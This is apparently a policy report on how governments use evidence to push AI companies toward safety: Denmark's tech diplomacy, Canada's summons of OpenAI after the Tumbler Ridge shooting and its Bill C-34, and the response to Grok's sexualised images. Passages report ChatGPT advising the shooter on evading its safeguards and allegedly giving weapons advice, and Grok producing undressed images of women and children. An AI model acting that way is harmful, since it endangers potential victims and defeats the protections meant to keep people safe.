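# How national governments use evidence to persuade AI companies to reduce risk

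## How governments and AI companies talk, and what counts as evidence

A government that wants an artificial intelligence company to make its products safer can pass a law or try to persuade the company. To persuade it, ministers or officials usually meet the company's executives, show them what a product has done or might do in that particular country, and ask for a change, such as a new safeguard or better performance in a local language. Canada's ministers did this with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after a shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Several governments did it with xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had made. Governments most often get a voluntary commitment in return, which is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it.

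Most of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) are based in the United States and China. Other governments, such as those of Canada, India and Denmark, are therefore usually asking a favour of a foreign company that receives many other requests.

### The channels

Governments and AI companies usually talk in private meetings, which are the hardest channel to study because outsiders learn only what the two sides choose to release afterwards. In these meetings, officials can share confidential material such as a police file, and executives can admit to problems they would deny in public. A summons is a similar meeting that ministers announce publicly beforehand. Usually no law obliges the executives to attend, but they come because refusing would itself make the news.

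A parliamentary hearing puts questions and answers on the record. A committee can often compel witnesses in its own country, but seldom a chief executive who lives abroad. A hearing also reveals only what the questioners know to ask about. *How to Be A Digital Humanist in International Relations* says that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook faced "seemingly ill-prepared lawmakers" when he first testified before the US Congress in 2018.

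Some governments have a permanent channel for talking to AI companies. A technology ambassador is a diplomat posted to an industry. A state testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examines models itself and brings its own findings to discussions with companies. Leaders' summits bring many governments and companies together, and a company can sign a pledge there alongside its rivals, much as leading AI firms did at the White House in 2023.

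Countries combine these approaches according to their resources. Speakers at a book launch summarised in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* contrasted Brazil, which deals with companies from its own capital, with Switzerland, which keeps a presence in Silicon Valley, and with African states that try to act as a region.

### Denmark's technology ambassador

Denmark was the first country to create such an ambassador. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the post in 2017 and, in HuffPost's *TechPlomacy*, promised "prioritized and comprehensive relations" with Google, Facebook, Apple, Alibaba and others, modelled on Denmark's relations with countries. The first holder was Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo and Afghanistan. When he was appointed, he argued that the top Silicon Valley firms carried more weight in the world than many countries, according to a Reuters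 report in Fortune, *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017). *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard, 2020) later used the term "diplomatic deficit" for the gap left when new technology and the companies behind it outgrew the old structures of foreign ministries.

The companies were less concerned about the deficit. Eight months into the job, Klynge described some of them as "very, very difficult to get access to" in Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018). He had taken care not to sound like a regulator, but this had gained him little, so he took a harder tone in public. He also saw large differences between firms, and singled out Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as willing to talk.

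A year later he told the New York Times the story that people still tell about the post. According to the newspaper's profile *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (2019), Klynge needed nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the biggest companies, which he would not name. They had agreed in advance to discuss topics including taxes, cybersecurity and misinformation. When Klynge arrived, he was offered a tour of the headquarters. The executive then came in, complained briefly about European regulation, said there was no time for the meeting and left. As Klynge was leaving the building, the executive phoned to call him back and gave him a goody bag with a company T-shirt and cap. In two years Klynge had not met Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple.

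This account of an unnamed company comes from one diplomat, who had a new office to justify and so had reasons to make the story compelling. But other sources support him. A Facebook spokesman conceded to the New York Times that the company had needed "a few meetings" to understand what Klynge was for, though he described the later dialogue as good and constructive. *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, concluded that the companies had not wanted diplomatic relations and that the lack of access to their leaders had damaged Denmark's aims. Denmark's small size explains much of this. It had 5.8 million people and fewer than 0.3 percent of Facebook's users.

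Klynge worked around his limited access by cultivating lower-ranking employees, former staff, smaller competitors and campaign groups. His team of about eleven sent cables home on what was going on inside the companies. He could point to at least one result. After an Islamist terrorist killed a Danish citizen in Morocco in 2018, he quickly reached people at Facebook and Google to get the video of the killing taken down. The request was narrow and urgent, and no company wanted to defend the video in public. He had made less progress on taxes and misinformation, which affect the companies' business.

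Denmark's tech ambassador left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft. He had already indicated to the newspaper Politiken that meaningful discussions with tech companies were hard to get, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020).

His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, sounded more hopeful. In *Updating diplomacy*, an essay for the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, she wrote that access to a headquarters makes a difference but "takes time and effort", that a government has to offer something, and that companies differ from one another as much as countries do. She also thought the industry sincerely wanted to understand what worried governments. Perhaps the companies had changed after several years of scandal, or perhaps she asked for different things. Her office later moved her posting from Palo Alto to Copenhagen, though the Silicon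 Valley office stayed open. *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* explains that the move was meant to let her work more through the European Union and other regions.

By September 2026, Meldgaard had also moved into business, as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, according to Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026). Sparrow is a Danish quantum-technology firm, not a tech giant, and neither move is evidence that an ambassador treated any company leniently. Still, dealing with a company that may be a future employer can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

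Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this worked. Grottola (2025), in *Tech Diplomacy as Experimentalist Governance*, a Geneva doctoral thesis on Denmark and Switzerland, noted how little data and research existed on the subject. Most of the Danish record is the ambassadors' own testimony, and Klynge's testimony is about social media firms before ChatGPT. AI companies that want government customers may well respond faster than those firms did.

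### Why governments start with talk

The reason officials give most readily for starting with a meeting, despite that reception, is speed. Meldgaard made this case in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, in a Tech Policy Press interview published as Hendrix's *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (2023). The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. With 27 member states, she said, "we cannot and we should not create regulation within days or weeks", because the slow process gives citizens and civil society a voice. In the meantime, she wanted to use diplomacy to tell companies what the country expects of them beyond existing law. Denmark's digitisation minister was due in Silicon Valley about a month later to do this with the developers of the new models.

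Many governments also lack the legal power to do more. Some have no statute that covers a chatbot. Others have transferred the relevant powers to a larger body, as Denmark has given the EU much of its say over competition and privacy. Klynge told the New York Times that he often had to explain to executives that he did not work with Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who, as the EU's antitrust chief, had fined technology companies billions of dollars. Klynge could request meetings but could not impose fines. Denmark's EU membership did give him some leverage, because Denmark has a voice in writing EU rules.

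Even where a government has legal power over an AI company, that power is harder to use when the company is abroad. A regulator can fine a local subsidiary, if there is one, but the engineers, the servers and the people who decide what the model will refuse are usually in another jurisdiction. An order to hand over records may have to pass through a foreign court. A phone call reaches the right person the same day, which is why Meldgaard put so much weight on having built the network in advance.

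Governments also fear retaliation from the company or its home government. Priya Guha, a former British consul general in San Francisco, told the New York Times that economic ties remained a top priority for diplomats sent to deal with the industry. A minister who hopes for a data centre will hesitate to threaten its owner. Companies can also withdraw a product. Meldgaard recalled in the Hendrix interview how Meta, Facebook's parent, briefly cut off most Australian news media during a dispute over who should pay for journalism. In June 2026 the US president threatened heavy tariffs on the exports of any country that taxes the digital services of American companies, as Computerworld's *Trump raser mod digital skat* (2026) reported. His target was taxation, not AI safety, but a small exporting country could reasonably wonder whether pressing American companies on AI safety would also bring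 tariffs.

The people who conduct these talks do not see them as a substitute for law. The Danish government, in its *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, calls setting the rules for technology "a political responsibility". Companies may listen mainly because they expect binding rules if they refuse, in which case the talks depend on law.

### Four kinds of evidence, and who holds them

An ambassador meeting an AI company needs evidence of national circumstances, meaning facts about one country that bear on an AI risk. This evidence comes in four kinds, which differ a good deal in who has them.

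A local incident is a harm to particular people, such as a killing, a fraud or a fake nude image of a schoolgirl. The police, a coroner, the victims and the press each hold part of the evidence. Incidents persuade executives because they involve specific people and dates, and because voters have already heard of them. But a single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

National statistics are meant to supply evidence of harm. Police forces count crimes, hospitals count admissions, and hotlines count complaints, but few of these systems were designed to record AI's role. An officer who records an online fraud will rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages, let alone which one. Official figures can also appear a year or more after the products do.

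Test results come from running the model on chosen inputs and recording what it does. A ministry can test, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse advice about suicide in Danish than in English. Companies hold by far the most results, state institutes hold some, and university researchers can produce more with an ordinary account. Similar work by outsiders has had real influence. DIIS listed facial recognition systems that fail people of colour more often and résumé-screening software that demotes women, both of which researchers exposed. Tests are useful as evidence because a sceptical engineer can repeat them, but they don't show how many people ask the model for such things in practice.

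For harms that have not happened yet, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, a government has to rely heavily on expert forecasts, because waiting for an incident would mean waiting for the harm. These forecasts come from academics, intelligence agencies, testing institutes and the companies' own researchers, some of whom have worked with models that nobody outside the company has seen. A forecast is the easiest evidence for a company to dismiss, since the company can always find an expert who disagrees.

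In all four, the company tends to hold the evidence that would settle the argument. It has logs of what users typed and what the model answered, and it knows which accounts its staff flagged or banned, how many people in the country use the product, and how the model scored in tests before release. Suppose a ministry brings 40 complaints from parents about a chatbot's conversations with their children. The company replies that children in that country had two million conversations last month, that its filters stop nearly all the bad ones, and that it has since fixed the fault. All of that may be true, but the ministry can't check any of it, so its officials end up asking the company for evidence.

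The information gap between governments and platforms is wider for small languages. In the Hendrix interview, Meldgaard worried that platforms employed many moderators for English and very few for languages that hardly anyone on the US West Coast speaks. A Danish official can collect examples of posts that stayed up, but only the platform knows how many moderators read Danish and how much they miss.

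Governments have some ways round this. A court can order disclosure, slowly. Testers can probe the public product, though that yields no usage figures. Insiders talk, which is why Klynge spent so much time with former employees. DIIS recommended that Denmark pay for research and investigative journalism that documents harms, as material for negotiating rules. The same institute pointed to the limits of relying on a company's own researchers: Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who led work on AI ethics there, in 2020, after she objected to the suppression of a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google described her departure as a resignation.)

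The government has useful information too: police files, intelligence reports, and knowledge of local law and slang that a team in San Francisco lacks. This makes an exchange possible and fits Meldgaard's advice to bring something useful to the discussion.

### What counts as a change

Both sides tend to announce progress after a meeting, so it helps to grade what the company has actually done. A position shift is a change in what a company says, promises or does, and it has four steps. The first is a *statement*, in which the company acknowledges the problem or says it takes the matter seriously. The second is a *pledge* to take a specific action in the future. The third is *practice*, when the company changes its product, staffing or internal rules. The fourth is a *verified result*, when someone independent of the company has checked that the change is in place and works as intended. Facebook's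 remark about a "good and constructive dialogue" with Klynge barely qualifies as a statement.

A target set by Meldgaard's office, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, is a good test of the scale. For 2021 to 2023, the office aimed for concrete changes of conduct by major technology companies in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. *KPI 3*, its report on that target, lists three. Google made Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in its Play Store, TikTok limited the spread of a video of a Danish footballer's heart attack, and Apple approved Denmark's coronavirus pass for its App Store. All three count as practice on the scale. Anyone can easily verify the Google change by looking for Faroese in the Play Store. Verifying the TikTok claim would require the company's own figures on how many people saw the video before and after the call.

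Even when a change is verified, the government may not have caused it. The government's effect is the difference between what the company did and the counterfactual, which is what it would have done without the government's intervention. Suppose a company decides in March to introduce age checks worldwide in September. In June, a minister meets its executives and presents figures on children's use of the chatbot. In July, the company announces the age checks and thanks the minister, and newspapers credit the minister with the change. The age checks work well, but the company would have introduced them on the same date anyway. The meeting only led it to announce them earlier. If the March plan had covered only the United States, and the company had added the minister's country after the meeting, the government would have had a real effect, but the two cases would look almost the same to outsiders.

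A dated internal plan would show whether a company made a change because a government asked or had already scheduled it, but the company holds that plan. Without it, an observer can check whether the change also reached countries that never asked, since a safeguard that appears everywhere at once was probably already scheduled. The observer can also check whether rivals that attended no meeting made the same change in the same month, and whether the details match the government's request. For example, a safeguard that names a national police contact probably wasn't already scheduled.

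The participants' own accounts also cannot settle whether a government changed a company's conduct. An office with a target for changed conduct has a reason to claim credit, and a company loses nothing by agreeing and gains goodwill. Sometimes a company has the opposite bias and insists that it had planned the change all along, so that other governments do not learn that pressure works. The Danish office was fairly careful in the Apple case, claiming only to have helped "expedite" the approval. Apple would very likely have approved a government's coronavirus pass eventually. If so, the ambassador's call brought the approval forward by an unknown number of days during a vaccination campaign.

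## Canada and OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human reviewers read the conversations and closed the account for breaking the company's rules. They also considered a law-enforcement referral, which means passing a user's conversations to the police because they suggest a threat to life, but decided that the account did not meet the company's standard. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) gives that standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Some safety staff wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

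The user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people on 10 February 2026. The attacker killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack. The company did not discover that the person it had banned had also used a second account until the attacker's name was public.

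### What the ministers asked for

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. The ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him. Their evidence was a single local incident, though about as grave as any a government could present. OpenAI itself had disclosed the ban, which tied the shooting to the company's decisions.

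The ministers left the meeting unhappy, and Solomon complained the next day that OpenAI had offered nothing concrete, according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). He wanted "hard proposals" within days. He and his colleagues were concerned specifically with the threshold at which a company reports a worrying conversation to the police. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, thought better judgements about whether a threat was credible and imminent could prevent future killings. He added that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not make them very quickly.

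Fraser was threatening regulation, which works only if the company believes binding rules are a real prospect. The ministers had few other means of pressure. Canada's private-sector privacy law allows, but doesn't require, a company to give personal information to the authorities when it sees a risk of significant harm. No regulator could order OpenAI to disclose or change its referral rules. Owen and Hayes pointed out in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief addressed to Solomon and the culture minister, that Canada was the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor a law on online harms. The same gap had left Canada without powers over the chatbot Grok in January.

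Ottawa's record made its threat easy to doubt. Two relevant bills had died in Parliament before the 2025 election. One would have required AI companies to monitor their systems for safety problems and misuse, and the other, the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), dealt with social media. Solomon had promised to avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and his national AI strategy was late. Jennifer Raso, who teaches law at McGill University, described the summons to Global News as "too little, too late". But the culture minister, Marc Miller, was already responsible for a new online harms bill, and a Conservative MP offered her party's help with "smart policy". OpenAI took the threat seriously enough to answer within two days.

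### The letter of 26 February

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, made four promises in a letter to Solomon, with copies to the other three ministers. The meeting influenced some of these promises much more than others.

Of OpenAI's promises, the one about referral criteria most closely addressed the ministers' complaint. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started to revise the criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The revised criteria account for the possibility that a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time may still be about to hurt someone. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. She added that, under this protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

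On the four-step scale of statement, pledge, practice and verified result, the revised criteria count as practice, if her account is right. But according to the same account, the ministers did not cause the change. OpenAI had mentioned it to Global News on the evening of the meeting, in nearly the same words, without giving details. The meeting added a promise to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government and to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". This is a loose pledge with no date or number, so it would be hard to show later that OpenAI had broken it.

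If OpenAI loosened its criteria some months before February 2026, the new rules may well have been in place before the killings, and the June account would have met them. O'Leary did not say in her letter whether staff had rechecked accounts already banned for violence under the old rules. Such a review might have brought this account to the attention of the police in time. Ministers could have asked in February for a review of every other banned account in Canada. They could have checked the result without OpenAI's help, because the RCMP would know whether it had received a batch of old cases.

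Only one item in O'Leary's letter includes the words "Per the request of the Ministers". In it, OpenAI pledged to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, so that information would move quickly once the company had decided to make a referral. This is the clearest effect of the meeting, and the police could confirm whether the contacts exist. The gain is modest, though, because a direct contact speeds up only the referrals that OpenAI chooses to make, and in June 2025 it chose not to make one.

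A third promise was to fit ChatGPT's responses to the user's country and community. When ChatGPT detects that a user is in distress, or is pursuing something OpenAI prohibits, the company wants it to calm the situation and point to help nearby. O'Leary promised to "expand on" this existing commitment with helplines for the user's own country or region, where the location is known. Because the commitment already existed, the meeting probably influenced the Canadian details more than the general idea. This promise is also the easiest of the four for outsiders to check, since a researcher could open accounts in several provinces, write as a person in distress and note which helplines ChatGPT gives.

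With its last promise, OpenAI admitted that its existing system for spotting banned users who open new accounts had missed this one. O'Leary promised better detection, with priority for the highest-risk offenders, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the company's automated systems flag possible violence. By September OpenAI had said that it had improved its detection of repeat violators, Vennavally-Rao reported, but this rests on the company's word alone. To verify it, someone outside OpenAI would need to know how many banned users had come back and how many of them the system had caught, and even OpenAI can't count the ones it missed.

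O'Leary also offered to help the government bring together industry and local groups to write best practices for referrals. The offer would be useful to a government with no specialists in chatbot moderation, but it would also let OpenAI help write the standard by which ministers meant to judge it.

### Altman's apology and the institute's access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined the talks in March. The next month he apologised for the company's failure to report the account, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). An apology counts only as a statement on the scale, though it is a risky one for a company facing lawsuits over the same failure. JURIST considers it uncertain whether current law required OpenAI to report the account. The lawsuits may still uncover records that ministers can only request.

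The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, gained access to OpenAI's protocols. This was the government's best chance of a verified result, because the institute is independent of OpenAI and has the expertise to judge what it reads. But Solomon gave differing descriptions of how complete the access was. The institute's staff could work out whether OpenAI would now report the June account to the police if they saw the full criteria, but from a summary they could only judge whether the summary looked sensible.

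Even complete access to OpenAI's protocols would not show the institute whether the company's reviewers follow them. For that, it would need a sample of flagged conversations and the decision on each. Most of those conversations would belong to people who had done nothing wrong, and Canadian experts were already arguing about how much of this material anyone in government should see.

### Whether companies should tell the police more

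Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the fullest case against wider referral. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, he likens a chatbot conversation to a private message, because a prompt normally reaches only the user and the provider, whereas a social media post has an audience. Bill C-63 had exempted private messages and had not required platforms to search for harmful content on their own initiative. The justice department had relied on both limits when it argued that the bill respected the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A company looking for dangerous users would almost inevitably have to analyse everybody's prompts, and Geist has trouble seeing how this differs from analysing everybody's searches, texts and emails. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he made a comparison with Google, saying that Canadians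 would be reluctant to have it monitor their email and report on it.

Geist also expects too many reports. When the government proposed in 2021 to make platforms monitor users and report quickly to the police, critics warned that companies would report lawful speech to protect themselves. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten million Canadians use a chatbot and that in a year its filters wrongly mark one in ten thousand of them as dangerous. The police would receive a thousand false reports about novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on, and would have to pick out perhaps two or three real threats. Armed officers would visit some of the people wrongly reported, and others would stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone. Geist would instead make companies publish their rules for contacting the police and show how they apply them.

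The surveillance objection is fairly weak in this case, because OpenAI's systems had already scanned the conversations and its staff had already read them. In June 2025, a duty to report what the reviewers found alarming would have changed what OpenAI did after the review without adding any surveillance. The comparison with email is also imperfect, because an email provider carries other people's words, while a chatbot company's product writes half the conversation. In a survey of The Logic's subscribers, 77 percent said they would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, although nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy (El Shennawy, 2026). The subscribers are not a representative sample of the country, so the figure is weak evidence of what Canadians in general think.

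The reply is weaker as a general rule. If a duty covers only what a company's staff have read, the company can reduce that duty by having them read less. A law that closed this gap by requiring companies to look would create the general monitoring that Geist objects to. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), an interview with the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, opens with a warning that automatic reporting is "more complicated than it sounds".

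Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes share the worry about reporting but want the law to cover how companies build their products as well. They propose requiring chatbot companies to assess the risks of their products, publish plans to reduce those risks, design for the ages of their users and answer to an independent enforcer. They would have put these requirements in a revived Online Harms Act, which Geist thought was the wrong law to use.

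The case for design duties is partly that they cover more conversations than referrals do. A referral helps only if a filter flags the user, a reviewer takes the threat seriously and the police act in time. A change in how the model answers affects every conversation, including those that no filter flags, and sends nobody's words to the police. But a user intent on violence can leave a chatbot that refuses to help, and then no one has been warned. Design duties therefore reduce the number of cases in which referral matters, but they don't settle what a company should do when a reviewer is looking at such a case.

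### What Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Public debate has mostly been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The bill also creates a separate category for chatbot services. This category covers services whose user numbers exceed a threshold that cabinet would set later, and smaller services that cabinet judges to pose a significant risk.

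Most of the chatbot duties concern design. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. A company would also have to reduce the risk that its chatbot passes itself off as a person or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people, or encourages suicide or violence.

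The bill does less about notifying the police than ministers had threatened. In February they said that any government action would focus on the threshold for telling the police. C-34 would require each company to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, but it sets no threshold and creates no duty to report to the police. The plan must set out "the criteria and processes, if any" by which the company decides whether to notify the police. It must also give the number of notifications, the forces that received them and the circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none.

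The Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP and what it should send. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* lists this among the regulator's tasks. The guidelines are advisory, and the clause that creates them attaches no penalty. Geist had argued for roughly this arrangement in March. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) welcomed the decision not to make reporting compulsory and noted that a later statutory review must recommend whether to do so. He describes this as a five-year review, while DLA Piper expects a first review of the whole act within three years of its coming into force.

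The disclosure rules would do more than O'Leary's promises to address the government's lack of evidence. She spoke about transparency in general terms, while the rules would require OpenAI to report how many referrals it makes. The Commission could summon witnesses, inspect companies and accredit outside researchers to examine their data. Before another meeting like the one in February, a minister would at least know the company's referral rules and how often it had used them. OpenAI would still write its own plan and assess its own safeguards, so the usefulness of the numbers would depend on the Commission's willingness to check them.

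Bill C-34 only partly settles the privacy dispute. It does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but its exemption for private messaging covers social media and other online services, not chatbots. A chatbot also can't interrupt a user who announces a killing unless some system is checking conversations for such announcements. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that vague duties and large penalties will lead companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. More monitoring seems likely, but more reporting is less certain because the bill penalises companies for failing to reduce risk, not for failing to report. A cautious legal department might report anyway, as an easy way to show that the company had been diligent.

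The Commission could fine a company up to 10 million dollars or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a court could fine it up to 20 million dollars or 5 percent for the worst offences. These penalties are large, but the government's earlier Bill C-63 would have set the percentages higher, at 6 and 8. Geist suspects the government was trying to reduce the risk of a trade fight with the United States, which had already signalled that it regarded such rules as an irritant.

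AI safety campaigners cautiously welcomed the bill. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, saw it as an important first step whose effect depends on the details. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reported a more pointed objection from Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, who wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. No referral rule would fix this design fault, which looked much more relevant to Tumbler Ridge three months later.

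### What the minister had not known

On 24 September the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of what the attacker's two ChatGPT accounts contained. The public already knew that OpenAI had banned one account over discussions of gun violence and that a second existed. The reporter, Mark Follman, described long exchanges about weapons and mass killing. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but according to Follman it also advised the user on how to avoid the company's safeguards after the ban. The Canadian Press reported that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was shocked (*Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026).

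*AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported a statement from the office of Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that he had not known of the specific conversations. By then he had summoned OpenAI, received its letter and seen his government introduce a bill. A magazine journalist saw the chats, or large parts of them, before Solomon knew what was in them. The police had held the material from the second account since OpenAI discovered that account, but it was evidence in a criminal investigation. The public safety minister had told reporters in February that he was relying on that investigation for answers.

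The Canadian Press noted that Follman's article does not describe its sources. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter, and that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions. In November, Follman (2026) brought the story to Canadian readers of The Tyee in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. Another media report later that month made further allegations about weapons advice, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). All these reports concern excerpts from records that only OpenAI and the police are known to hold in full.

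If the reports are accurate, the ministers had asked in February about only part of the problem. They knew that OpenAI had banned a user and told nobody, so they asked about the threshold for telling the police. Had they seen the chats, they would surely also have asked why the safeguards failed and whether OpenAI had tested the model for that weakness. Follman asks whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what anyone did about it, but has no answer. This matters for O'Leary's promises, because looser referral criteria would not have helped if the systems never flagged the account. In that case, the detection thresholds were at fault. If the systems did flag it, a reviewer may have repeated the June mistake, possibly under the new rules.

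None of O'Leary's four promises directly addresses a model that helps a user get around its own safeguards, though the one about de-escalation and local helplines comes nearest. C-34 comes closer because it would require a company to reduce the risk that its chatbot encourages violence. But its duty to interrupt a conversation depends on the user expressing an intention, and a user who has learned what the filters look for may never clearly express one.

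### The bill in December 2026

The September reports revived the threat of legislation. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026) could not establish whether he meant C-34 or something new, in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*. The House of Commons debated C-34 in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November, according to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*.

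Miller appeared before the committee on 1 December and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of what online hate can lead to. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and that amendments would follow in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will in effect decide which amendments pass. The most prominent dispute is over the age ban, followed by the definition of hate speech. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked MPs to write design questions, such as addictive features and "interactive safeguards", into the act so that companies know their safety plans must cover them. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Miller did not respond to the idea at the hearing.

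The chatbot rules cannot take effect until the bill passes, and the most contested part of the bill is an age ban that does not concern chatbots. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar ban in August, and Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that Canada's version was open to challenge too. He also counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 of them to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. DLA Piper expects that it may take years for all the provisions to come into force, even if Parliament moves quickly. In the meantime, OpenAI decides when to call the RCMP, because privacy law permits such calls but does not require them.

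## Governments and xAI over sexualised images made by Grok

In January 2026, a month before Canada's ministers summoned OpenAI, governments on several continents were confronting Elon Musk's xAI. Users of X, a social network in the same group, were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. The governments wanted much the same thing, but some could block Grok or fine X, while others could only ask. We can therefore compare what different powers achieve against one company, although the governments acted so close together in time that their effects are hard to separate.

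### How the images spread and who counted them

People can use Grok in three ways. The @Grok account replies in public threads on X, where anyone can see the images it makes. Users can also talk to Grok privately within X, or through a separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Use surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

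Anyone with an X account could collect evidence of the images Grok was making, and several groups did, whereas only OpenAI and the police had the full chats after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January and used a Google model to label them. The model classified 53 percent as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 2 percent as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked the second group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. A manual check of 100 images supported the model's figures on attire, but a sample that small could be out by ten percentage points.

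Conger and colleagues at The New York Times estimated that @Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women between 31 December and 8 January, or 41 percent of the 4.4 million images it posted in that period. They took the 4.4 million figure from an analytics firm, ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and reviewed a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X's owner had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Sampling error could put the true number of sexualised images of children anywhere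 from about 19,000 to 28,000, but would change the three million by only about 30,000 either way. The three million depends more on what the group counted as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the group counted men as well as women, and swimwear as well as underwear, and did not assess whether the people shown had consented to the edits. Some of the images may therefore have been pictures that people wanted of themselves.

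Both of these large estimates came out on 22 January, after X had announced its main restrictions, so they cannot have caused those restrictions. In the first two weeks, ministers had the images themselves, press reports, Bouchaud's sample and a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Her count put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85 percent, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. This evidence was apparently enough to show that what Grok was doing was indefensible, even without an estimate of the total.

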